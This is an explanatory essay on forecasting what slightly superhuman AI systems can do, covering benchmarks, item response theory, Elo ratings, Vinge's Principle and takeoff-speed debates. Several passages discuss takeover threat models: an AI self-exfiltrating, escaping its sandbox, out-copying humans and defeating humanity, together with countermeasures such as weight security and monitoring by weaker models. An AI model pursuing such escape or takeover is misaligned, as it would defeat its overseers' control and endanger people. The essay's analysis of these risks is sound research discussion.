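# Predicting What AI Systems Slightly More Capable Than Humans Can Do

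## What it means to predict the abilities of a slightly superhuman system

Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what an AI system will be able to do before its developer has finished building it. Most of these systems are language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing and code. Developers then train them further to hold a conversation, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers choose a model's size and training data, but they discover much of what it can do by trying it out. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that developers mostly harness abilities that come out of one simple, hard-to-interpret training process, rather than designing each ability.

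Forecasting gets harder when the next system may be slightly superhuman, meaning somewhat better than the best humans at some or many tasks but not beyond comparison with them. A forecaster can use what a competent person would do as a guide to systems below that level, but no person can serve as a guide above it. People disagree about how much forecasting is still possible without that guide, partly because they use the same words for different things. In this debate, "capability" means what a system can do when someone uses it competently, not what it will choose to do.

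### Four things one might predict

A forecaster could try to predict a system's scores on existing tests, the new abilities it will have, the particular actions it will take, or the outcome of those actions. A forecaster can sometimes predict the outcome without being able to predict the actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, even as the car approaches the junction, but is confident of reaching the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a different route.

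The same friend also illustrates the difference between predicting scores and predicting abilities. Anyone would guess that an experienced driver could pass the standard driving test again. But the test doesn't cover reversing a trailer or driving on ice, so that guess doesn't help predict whether the friend has since learned to do either. Even a passenger who predicted both the score and the abilities correctly couldn't be sure of catching the flight, because a landslide might have closed the road.

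Yudkowsky also illustrates this with chess. A weak player watching Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, would guess the same next move for him as for an ordinary grandmaster. The onlooker's belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability they give to his winning. One reader of the essay objected that this is unremarkable, since a thermostat will hold a room at 20°C even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. The objection is fair. To forecast an outcome, the forecaster must know what the system is aiming at and have grounds for thinking it competent. Kasparov was clearly trying to win and had a long record, but an AI system that nobody has built yet has no record, and its developers may be unsure of its aims.

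AI systems already do better on some tests than in practice. The test SWE-bench Verified gives a system real faults in open-source software and grades each repair automatically. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined how many of the passing repairs the software's maintainers would accept. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, though METR adds that human feedback or better prompting could make the systems more useful than this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research work than test-based forecasts imply.

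Scores on familiar tests can also fail to reveal a new ability. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the model was much better than its predecessor at controlling robots, even on tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A forecaster could have predicted the model's coding scores exactly and still not have expected this improvement.

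### What "slightly superhuman" can mean

The phrase "somewhat more capable than humans" doesn't specify which humans. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ enormously at any given mental task. "Human level" therefore covers everything from a beginner to the best person alive, and a system can take years to move through that range.

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* distinguishes levels of ability and roughly dates them for computer chess. Just before 1996, machines played like exceptionally strong humans. By 2006, they always beat humans. They did not become what Arbital calls efficient, meaning that human advice no longer improves their play, until around 2016. For about a decade in between, a machine could beat any single person but still lose to a person working with a machine, so being better than the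 best human did not mean being better than the best team.

Arbital also describes what operators should expect at each level of capability. A system weaker than its operators may make moves that surprise them, but its results should not. Operators of a superhuman system have to allow for it doing things that people find difficult or impossible.

Superhuman performance can be narrow or general. A chess program is narrowly superhuman because it beats everyone in one bounded field. General capability is competence across most mental work, including unfamiliar tasks. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* uses the general sense to describe a stage at which AI begins to exceed people modestly across almost all economically meaningful tasks. But a real system that is slightly superhuman overall would probably be hugely superhuman at some tasks. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future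 of AI, observed that a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them.

What a system can do also depends on how many tries it gets. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in five attempts, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That is enough when a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a proof that a computer can check. A system that gets a spreadsheet right nine times in ten has only a 59% chance of getting it right in all of five independent runs, and an accountant may care more about that. On a test built from real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Google's *We’re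 launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) introduces a test of 544 elementary questions, meant to measure whether a model gets such questions, and slight variations on them, right every time.

The answer also depends on cost. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that matches a human at any price from one that does so at a human's price. Even an expensive machine matters to anyone worried about AI being misused or acting on its own, but AI would transform the labour market only once it could match humans at a human's price.

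METR (2026) has tried to measure when an AI system is better value than a person. It notes that most tests of AI systems on AI research have no human result to compare with, or have one only for a fixed 8 or 40 hours of work. It instead uses the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an AI system and spending on a person produce the same improvement. The AI system is better value only below that budget.

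METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or some $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models tested had horizons ranging from $0 to $3,300, so the best of them beat human labour on a budget of $1,000 but lost to it at $10,000. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

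### Tests, hidden ability and training loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between the systems tested. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two leading models scored 90% and 95% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, in September 2026. Those scores leave little room for a better model to stand out.

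That same month, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its combined index because models had saturated it. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* (2026), a five-point gap between the same two models disappeared over one week of such revisions, although only the choice of tests had changed.

Researchers get around this by treating each score as a symptom of something they cannot observe directly, a hidden ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares it to the Elo rating of a chess player, which sums up results against many opponents in one number. The mathematics comes from item response theory, which grew up in educational testing as a way to compare students who had sat different exams. Its standard formula is:

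chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, θ − b is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the formula to individual mathematics questions. Epoch's main scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same curve for a model's expected score on a whole benchmark.

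Epoch AI's *Methodology* works through examples from ARC-AGI, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-2, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of b = 145.4, but their slopes differ. For a model of ability θ = 150 on ARC-AGI, θ − b is 4.6. Multiplying this by the slope of 0.21 gives 0.97, which the logistic function converts to an expected score of 72%.

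| Ability θ | Expected score on WeirdML (a = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Saturation follows from the formula. At an ability of 165 the expected ARC-AGI score is 98.4%, and at 175 it is 99.8%. Those ten points of ability raise the score by less than two percentage points, while ten points lower on the scale raised it by 47. A test-maker can widen the useful range by mixing easy and hard questions, but then only a few questions help measure any one level of ability, so the result becomes noisy. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains this trade-off.

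In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. The errors were partly systematic, as Anthropic's models did better than their ability scores implied on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number truly captures what a model can do, but they use one because it is simple and works tolerably well.

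Given a good guess at the next system's θ, a forecaster can use the formula to predict its likely score on any benchmark that researchers have already calibrated. The formula cannot predict abilities that no benchmark tests. It is also less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because nearly every model so far sits on the flat bottom of the curve, which makes the benchmarks' true difficulty hard to estimate. The scale also has no mark for human level. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses only the scores of AI models. A rating of 170 therefore places a system above GPT-5, but a forecaster cannot tell from the index alone how that system compares with the best human.

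Pretraining loss is a more basic measure that needs no exam questions. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity on the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from roughly 37% to 47%. These percentages don't directly measure mathematical ability, so people dispute how much a forecaster can infer from them.

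### Why the answer matters

Safety plans for advanced AI often rely on claims about what a system cannot do. A developer who is sure that the next model cannot help to make a biological weapon, escape from the computers it runs on or take over AI research can go without safeguards against those dangers. Testing the finished model helps, but the developer has to plan security and staffing before that model exists. Underestimating a system is also a worse error than overestimating it, because it may leave no defence in place, while overestimating wastes money and causes delay. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them today. He therefore proposes common limits on measures such as loss, which developers would promise not to cross until they can monitor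 AI behaviour better. Such thresholds work only if someone anticipates reaching them. In November 2026 METR staff estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. They had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their colleague Ajeya Cotra concluded that the company seemed already to have crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

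As of December 2026, AI is superhuman in parts of mathematics, where models have settled questions that specialists had long failed to answer. Elsewhere its abilities are uneven. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), by a professor of entrepreneurship, describes what happened when he asked Claude Fable 5.2 for an original research paper. The model produced a clever study, better on a first read than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted.

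There are three competing views on how far beyond human level people can predict AI abilities. The first, which goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that people cannot foresee the methods of a system smarter than they are. The second is that AI progress is gradual enough for forecasters to extrapolate from today's systems to the next ones. The third is that a small advantage over humans makes little difference in many fields, so a slightly superhuman system would achieve results similar to known ones.

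## The view that a smarter system's methods cannot be foreseen

In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", an early story by Vernor Vinge. In it, as Olson recounts in *Singularity*, a computer raises the intelligence of a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory to human level. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, in which a human's intelligence is raised the same way. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's account of the episode. Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines a mind greater than their own faces this problem, and that it would also arise in real history once such minds existed.

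In 1982 Vinge told an AI conference that people would be unable to understand whatever followed superhuman intelligence. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he compares their position to that of a goldfish in our world. If Mark Twain were brought to the present in a time machine, he would understand it after a day or two of explanation, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

People can understand things they could not have predicted. Twain could not have predicted the internet, but he could have followed an explanation of it, which a goldfish could not. Someone watching a slightly superhuman system is presumably much closer to Twain than to the goldfish, so the open question for such systems is how much people can predict.

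### Vinge's Principle

Campbell's remark becomes an argument in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, where the smarter mind is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose you could predict, without a computer's help, exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. You could then sit down at a board and play whatever move you predicted.
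3. You would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But you don't play as well as Deep Blue.
5. So you cannot predict all of its moves.

It follows that programmers who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to foresee its moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument to any system smarter than every person. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that it is smarter than everyone.

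This argument is valid, but it shows only that no one could predict every decision. A person might still get nine in ten right. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than random guessing. He also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some given way. But the theorem applies equally to stupid and clever programs, so it gives no reason to expect predictability to change at human level.

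One reader of Arbital's page objected that anyone could work out Deep Blue's exact move by doing its calculations with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, though the reader admitted it would take far too long. Vinge's Principle is therefore about people who have to predict a system's choice with much less computation than the system uses to make it. Forecasting an AI system before it is built is even harder, because there is no finished program to work through.

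### Vingean uncertainty and RandomBlue

A weaker mind can still know something about a stronger one. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew the moves would be aimed at winning, because they had written the criterion for choosing them. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less confident about its next move and more confident about the result.

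In a thought experiment from Arbital, you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down a probability for every move it could make. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you know almost nothing about chess. If there are 20 legal moves, you can give each one 5%, and over many turns the moves you rated at 5% will come up 5% of the time. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you wrote down.

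Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner. The program rated that move above the one you expected, so you have probably missed something. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked at random a move that is as poor as you thought, and your prospects have improved.

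In real chess, many moves have a value that players miss if they stop calculating too early. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that a sacrifice can look poor until a computer has searched quite far ahead, and then become the best move. A trap has the opposite effect, because it invites a bad move that even a chess program may rate well at first. Both effects were involved in the trap that did much to win Viswanathan Anand the 2008 world championship match against Vladimir Kramnik.

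You can have the same expectations about each move by RandomBlue and Deep Blue but different expectations about the game, because your probabilities partly measure your own ignorance of chess. Suppose a game turns on ten positions, each with one winning move and one losing move, and you can't tell which is which. You give each move 50%. RandomBlue has a one in 1,024 chance of finding all ten winning moves. Deep Blue, if it can see far enough ahead, finds them all. Your 50% was a reasonable forecast for each separate move by either player, but it left out your knowledge that Deep Blue will make whichever move is good.

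A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not have this problem, because it would work out which move wins in each position and replace every 50% with 100% or 0%. A lottery using those probabilities would play exactly as Deep Blue does.

A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, asked why any of this requires intelligence, since nobody can predict a single coin toss but anyone can predict that a long series will come out at about half heads. A comment under the original *Belief in Intelligence* answers this with the example of a pinball machine. If you know the chance that the ball will bounce left or right at each point, you can calculate where it will end up. With coins, pinball machines and RandomBlue, the odds for the steps determine the odds for the result. But you cannot work out how likely Kasparov is to win from the odds you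 would give for each of his moves.

### Strategies that nobody has imagined

In chess, the rules determine every option and the difficulty lies in choosing between them, but most activities have no complete list of options. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. The term applies within a particular field. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

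In the strong form of this view, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because the machine relies on facts they don't know. *Strong uncontainability* names some of these facts, such as the relation between pressure and temperature and the use of electricity to drive a compressor.

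Tic-tac-toe is an exception because a human can learn to play it perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against that person. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* contrasts such games with rich domains, in which more computing power keeps finding better solutions than the best one so far. Some very hard problems are not rich either. If a problem has one brilliant answer and countless equally useless ones, and nothing indicates where to search, an advanced system may do no better than a person.

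Yudkowsky adds that the exception for closed games applies only if the computer is properly sealed off from the world. A tic-tac-toe program that could turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have moves that are not in the rules.

A system can surprise people before it is as smart as they are. Yudkowsky points out that a program that is less competent than a human overall may still search among possibilities that humans find hard to handle, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

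The air conditioner is also an odd example of superior intelligence, because its inventors had no better brains than the eleventh-century householder. Their advantage was nine centuries of other people's discoveries. This suggests that an agent could be strongly uncontainable without being much cleverer than we are, if it knew important facts that we did not. But a new AI system learns largely from what people have already written, so it would first have to discover those facts, and many of them would require experiments as well as thought.

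### When the lead is small

Deep Blue is usually the example of a mind whose moves nobody can foresee but whose victory everyone can. Yet it beat Kasparov by only 3.5 points to 2.5, as *Chess and Informatics* records. The Elo rating system shows how much the size of a lead matters. If d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Researchers use the same S-shaped curve for benchmarks, with a question in place of the opponent. For a lead of 200 points, d/400 is 0.5 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the formula gives 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

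| Lead in rating points | Stronger player's expected score per game | Weaker player's average points from ten games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, as the lecture notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) explain. An expected score of 0.64 might mean the stronger player wins 40% of games, draws 48% and loses 12%. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, although six games are far too few to measure a lead that small. Kasparov would have won the match if one of Deep Blue's wins had been a loss.

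An onlooker can be almost certain who will win a single game when one player is rated 800 points above the other, even without understanding any of the moves, but can't be confident when the gap is 100 points.

Repetition makes a small advantage more reliable. If two players separated by 100 Elo points play 100 independent games without draws, the stronger player has a more than 99% chance of winning most of them. By the same reasoning, a slightly superhuman system that made thousands of small trades might earn a predictable profit, while one that had only one chance to carry out a plan could easily fail. Elo ratings only model competitive games, so a similar lead in business or war might matter more or less, especially where chaos limits how far ahead anyone can plan.

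A small lead also makes the stronger player's moves easier to predict. A grandmaster might choose the same move as a slightly stronger program in 38 positions out of 40, and so predict nearly all of its moves, but still lose because of the other two. Vinge's Principle holds for this game, but it is of little use to a forecaster.

How much of a smarter system's behavior can be foreseen depends heavily on who is predicting. The onlooker in *Belief in Intelligence* was a weak player, and another grandmaster would have foreseen far more of Kasparov's moves. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, though he offers no measurements. If this is roughly right, a slightly superhuman system should only slightly surprise the leading experts in a field. Those experts can also use other AI systems to help them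 predict, whereas Arbital's version of the argument is about people working without machines.

### From unpredictable moves to unpredictable abilities

People may be able to predict what a system can do even if it is far more capable than they are. Nobody can foresee the moves of a modern chess program, but everyone knows it can beat people at chess. Yampolskiy himself cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can calculate their details without simulating every step. A system's abilities might likewise be predictable even if its individual decisions are not.

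Unpredictable moves imply unpredictable abilities only if there are useful options that people have not imagined and the system can find them. Arbital states that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies cognitive uncontainability, because of Vinge's Principle. But the definition of a rich domain already assumes that better solutions exist, so the principle alone does not establish that they do. A commenter on the same page complained that the discussion shifts between extremely powerful systems and intermediate ones, which are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The complaint seems right. Some unimagined option probably exists in almost any practical field, but the first system to overtake people may not find it.

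*Strong uncontainability* gives two reasons for accepting the premise. First, some fields, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and the tricks people have already discovered in them were often surprising. Second, people in the tenth century could not have guessed the limits of twentieth-century technology, and it would be strange if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of nature.

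There are also reasons to think some limits are known. Chemists know enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with chemical reactions. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, is weak evidence against abilities such as faster-than-light travel, since aliens who had them would be easier to detect.

Yampolskiy quotes others who replied directly to Vinge. Michael Nielsen argued that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational agents.

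These replies rebut the claim that people can know nothing about the future after superhuman AI, but they are much less useful for predicting what a system slightly better than the best humans can do. The laws of physics exclude faster-than-light travel, but they don't exclude finding a new way to break into computers or creating a new virus, the sort of abilities a developer would want to know about.

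### Yudkowsky and Soares on easy and hard predictions

The best-known recent argument that a smarter system would have options humans haven't imagined is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They define a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and argue that if anyone builds one using anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In much of the book, they argue that such a system would have goals that conflict with ours. But their conclusion also requires confidence that the system would win that conflict, even though nobody can say how.

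To justify that confidence, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* We can safely predict that a lottery ticket won't win without knowing which numbers someone will choose or which will come up. We also know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though we can't calculate where each molecule will go. According to *Book Review*, they also think it is fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually build a technology that physics allows, but much harder to predict when.

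Yudkowsky and Soares think that the outcome of a conflict with superintelligence is also easy to predict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish. We can be sure that Stockfish will beat any human, even though we don't know which moves it will play.

We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know how many combinations lose, that ice will melt because we have seen it melt, and that Stockfish will win because it has a long record of winning. These reasons may not apply to AI. We have no record of conflicts between humanity and a smarter opponent, and no list of the moves available in such a conflict. Confidence that a smarter system would win has to come from the premise that winning moves exist and that it could find them.

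The book supports that premise mainly with historical examples. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. A cavalry officer could not have predicted the army's weapons, just as the eleventh-century householder could not have predicted the air conditioner. They argue that a superintelligence could likewise use areas of science that people do not yet understand. The cavalry example has the same weakness as the air conditioner example, since the modern army's advantage comes from two centuries of research and industry.

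*Book Review* mentions a more recent case. Yudkowsky used to say that a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of working out the shape a protein takes. Many people called this crazy. DeepMind then solved much more of the problem with a system that was far from superintelligent. This is good evidence that people underestimate what AI can do. But Yudkowsky had predicted the ability, so the case also shows that someone can foresee an ability without foreseeing the method.

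Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that the AI would need a huge lead in intelligence. According to AI Frontiers, a fictional story in the book suggests that even an AI on a par with a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us. It could copy itself almost instantly, while people take about 20 years to raise an adult. It could also think much faster and work without breaks. This is perhaps the part of the book most relevant to slightly superhuman systems, and it depends on abilities that can be predicted, not on unimagined technology. A million copies of a system might therefore be far more capable than people even if each copy is only slightly better than the best human.

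*Book Review* mostly agrees with the book, and also says that the superintelligence would still get what it wanted without any technology that people have not already considered. If that is right, the book's prediction about who would win does not depend on unknown technologies, but a forecaster can learn little from it about which abilities a particular system will have.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, answers that intelligence is not the same as power. In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI system called Sable eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. They argue that a superintelligence could make such inventions quickly by running simulations, extracting more information from existing data and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these techniques might greatly speed up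 research, but thinks the inventions could still be difficult, "especially for only moderately superhuman AI systems".

Kraus also points out that people can take options away from an AI system. Developers could guard their models better so that a system could not steal a copy of itself, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more capable one writes. Such measures make the world a little more like tic-tac-toe, but they only work against methods that somebody has thought of. Kraus adds that an AI trying to take over might face billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side.

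The disagreement about slightly superhuman systems is largely about whether abilities arrive in a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to defeat humanity. Kraus finds no clear reason for this in the book, and guesses they are thinking of something like the leap from chimpanzees to humans. If there is such a break, the last safe system will be a poor guide to the next one. Without one, each new system's methods may still surprise people, but its abilities should be close enough to its predecessor's that forecasters can learn from the earlier system. Yudkowsky debated related questions with the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo in 2021.

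## The view that progress is gradual enough to extrapolate

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the best-known argument for expecting no sharp break between one AI system and the next. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano starts from the idea that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody usually manages the worse version first. When many groups are competing, the argument continues like this:

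1. Before anyone can build an extremely capable AI system, someone will be able to build a slightly less capable one.
2. The less capable system would still be enormously valuable.
3. Some competitor will therefore build it as soon as it is possible, without waiting for the better one.
4. The same is true of the system before that, and so on back to the systems of today.
5. So an AI system with striking new abilities will usually arrive shortly after one that has most of them.

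Christiano illustrates the third step with a fundraising example. If a company can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much for a system that would only transform it. This passage comes up in the transcript of a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, in which Yudkowsky first replied to the essay almost line by line.

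Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. After AI matched human output in a field, he expected it to take something like a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. If he is right, people will already be using systems slightly worse than the best humans before slightly superhuman ones arrive, and can extrapolate from them.

Gradual progress can still be very fast. Christiano's formal prediction is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years (2.8% growth a year). Doubling in four years would require 19% growth a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. He also described AI doubling the speed of the field of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals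 kept halving, they would add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months, so even a forecaster who predicted every step correctly would have only a year to act.

The economist Robin Hanson defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. He also thought that the first human-like AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, but Christiano's version of the gradual view doesn't assume that brain copies come first. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

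### Measuring jumps in the history of technology

If useful inventions usually have slightly worse predecessors, sudden jumps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts looked for them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last substantially updated in 2020, calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years early it came:

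size of jump in years = (new record − last record) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since last record)

Imagine that the longest flight by an electric drone rose steadily from 50 to 100 kilometres over five years, or 10 kilometres a year. Two years later, a new drone flies 400 kilometres. The extra 300 kilometres would have taken 30 years at the old rate but took only two, so the jump put the record 28 years ahead of the old trend.

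The answer depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Someone could equally say that the record had doubled in five years. At that rate, going from 100 to 400 kilometres takes two more doublings, or ten years, so the jump is worth only eight years. AI Impacts counted jumps of ten years or more, so it would have counted this one on the first reading but not on the second. The researchers therefore had to decide whether a straight line or an exponential curve fitted each trend better. They called a jump "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

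*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a report for AI Impacts, examined 37 trends and found ten events that produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps, of which only five were robust.

| Event | Record | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
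| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
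| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons made the largest jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. The best rating rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, doubling every 500 years, and then reached about 4,500 in 1945. That last increase is a little over 11 doublings, so by these round figures the jump was roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate, fairly close to AI Impacts' estimate. If the earlier growth is treated as linear, the jump was about three million years.

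The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump in speed only for short messages. Before 1858, a message between New York and London went by ship and took about nine days. The new cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, then failed after about a month. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, for which the cable was far faster than a ship, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

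A forecaster can use these results to estimate a base rate, or how often such jumps happen in general. On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, so someone who tracked a hundred separate AI abilities for ten years would expect to see about one. Of all new records, 1.4%, or about one in 70, were large robust jumps. Grace wrote that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

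However, a jump worth a century of progress is a very demanding standard for AI, because the field moves so quickly that much smaller jumps would matter. If an AI system went from slightly below the best human to well above in one step, and that step was worth three years of earlier progress, AI Impacts would not have counted it. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is good evidence against a single leap from today's systems to something unrecognisable, but much weaker evidence about whether a developer will be surprised by its next model.

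### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

AI Impacts looked for inventions that people suspected of causing a jump and then searched for data on them, so its trends are not a random sample. Of the trends studied, 32% had at least one large robust jump, which the researchers describe as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The bound is loose partly because they examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods. They also found many jumps where they weren't looking for any, which is one reason Grace raised her estimate.

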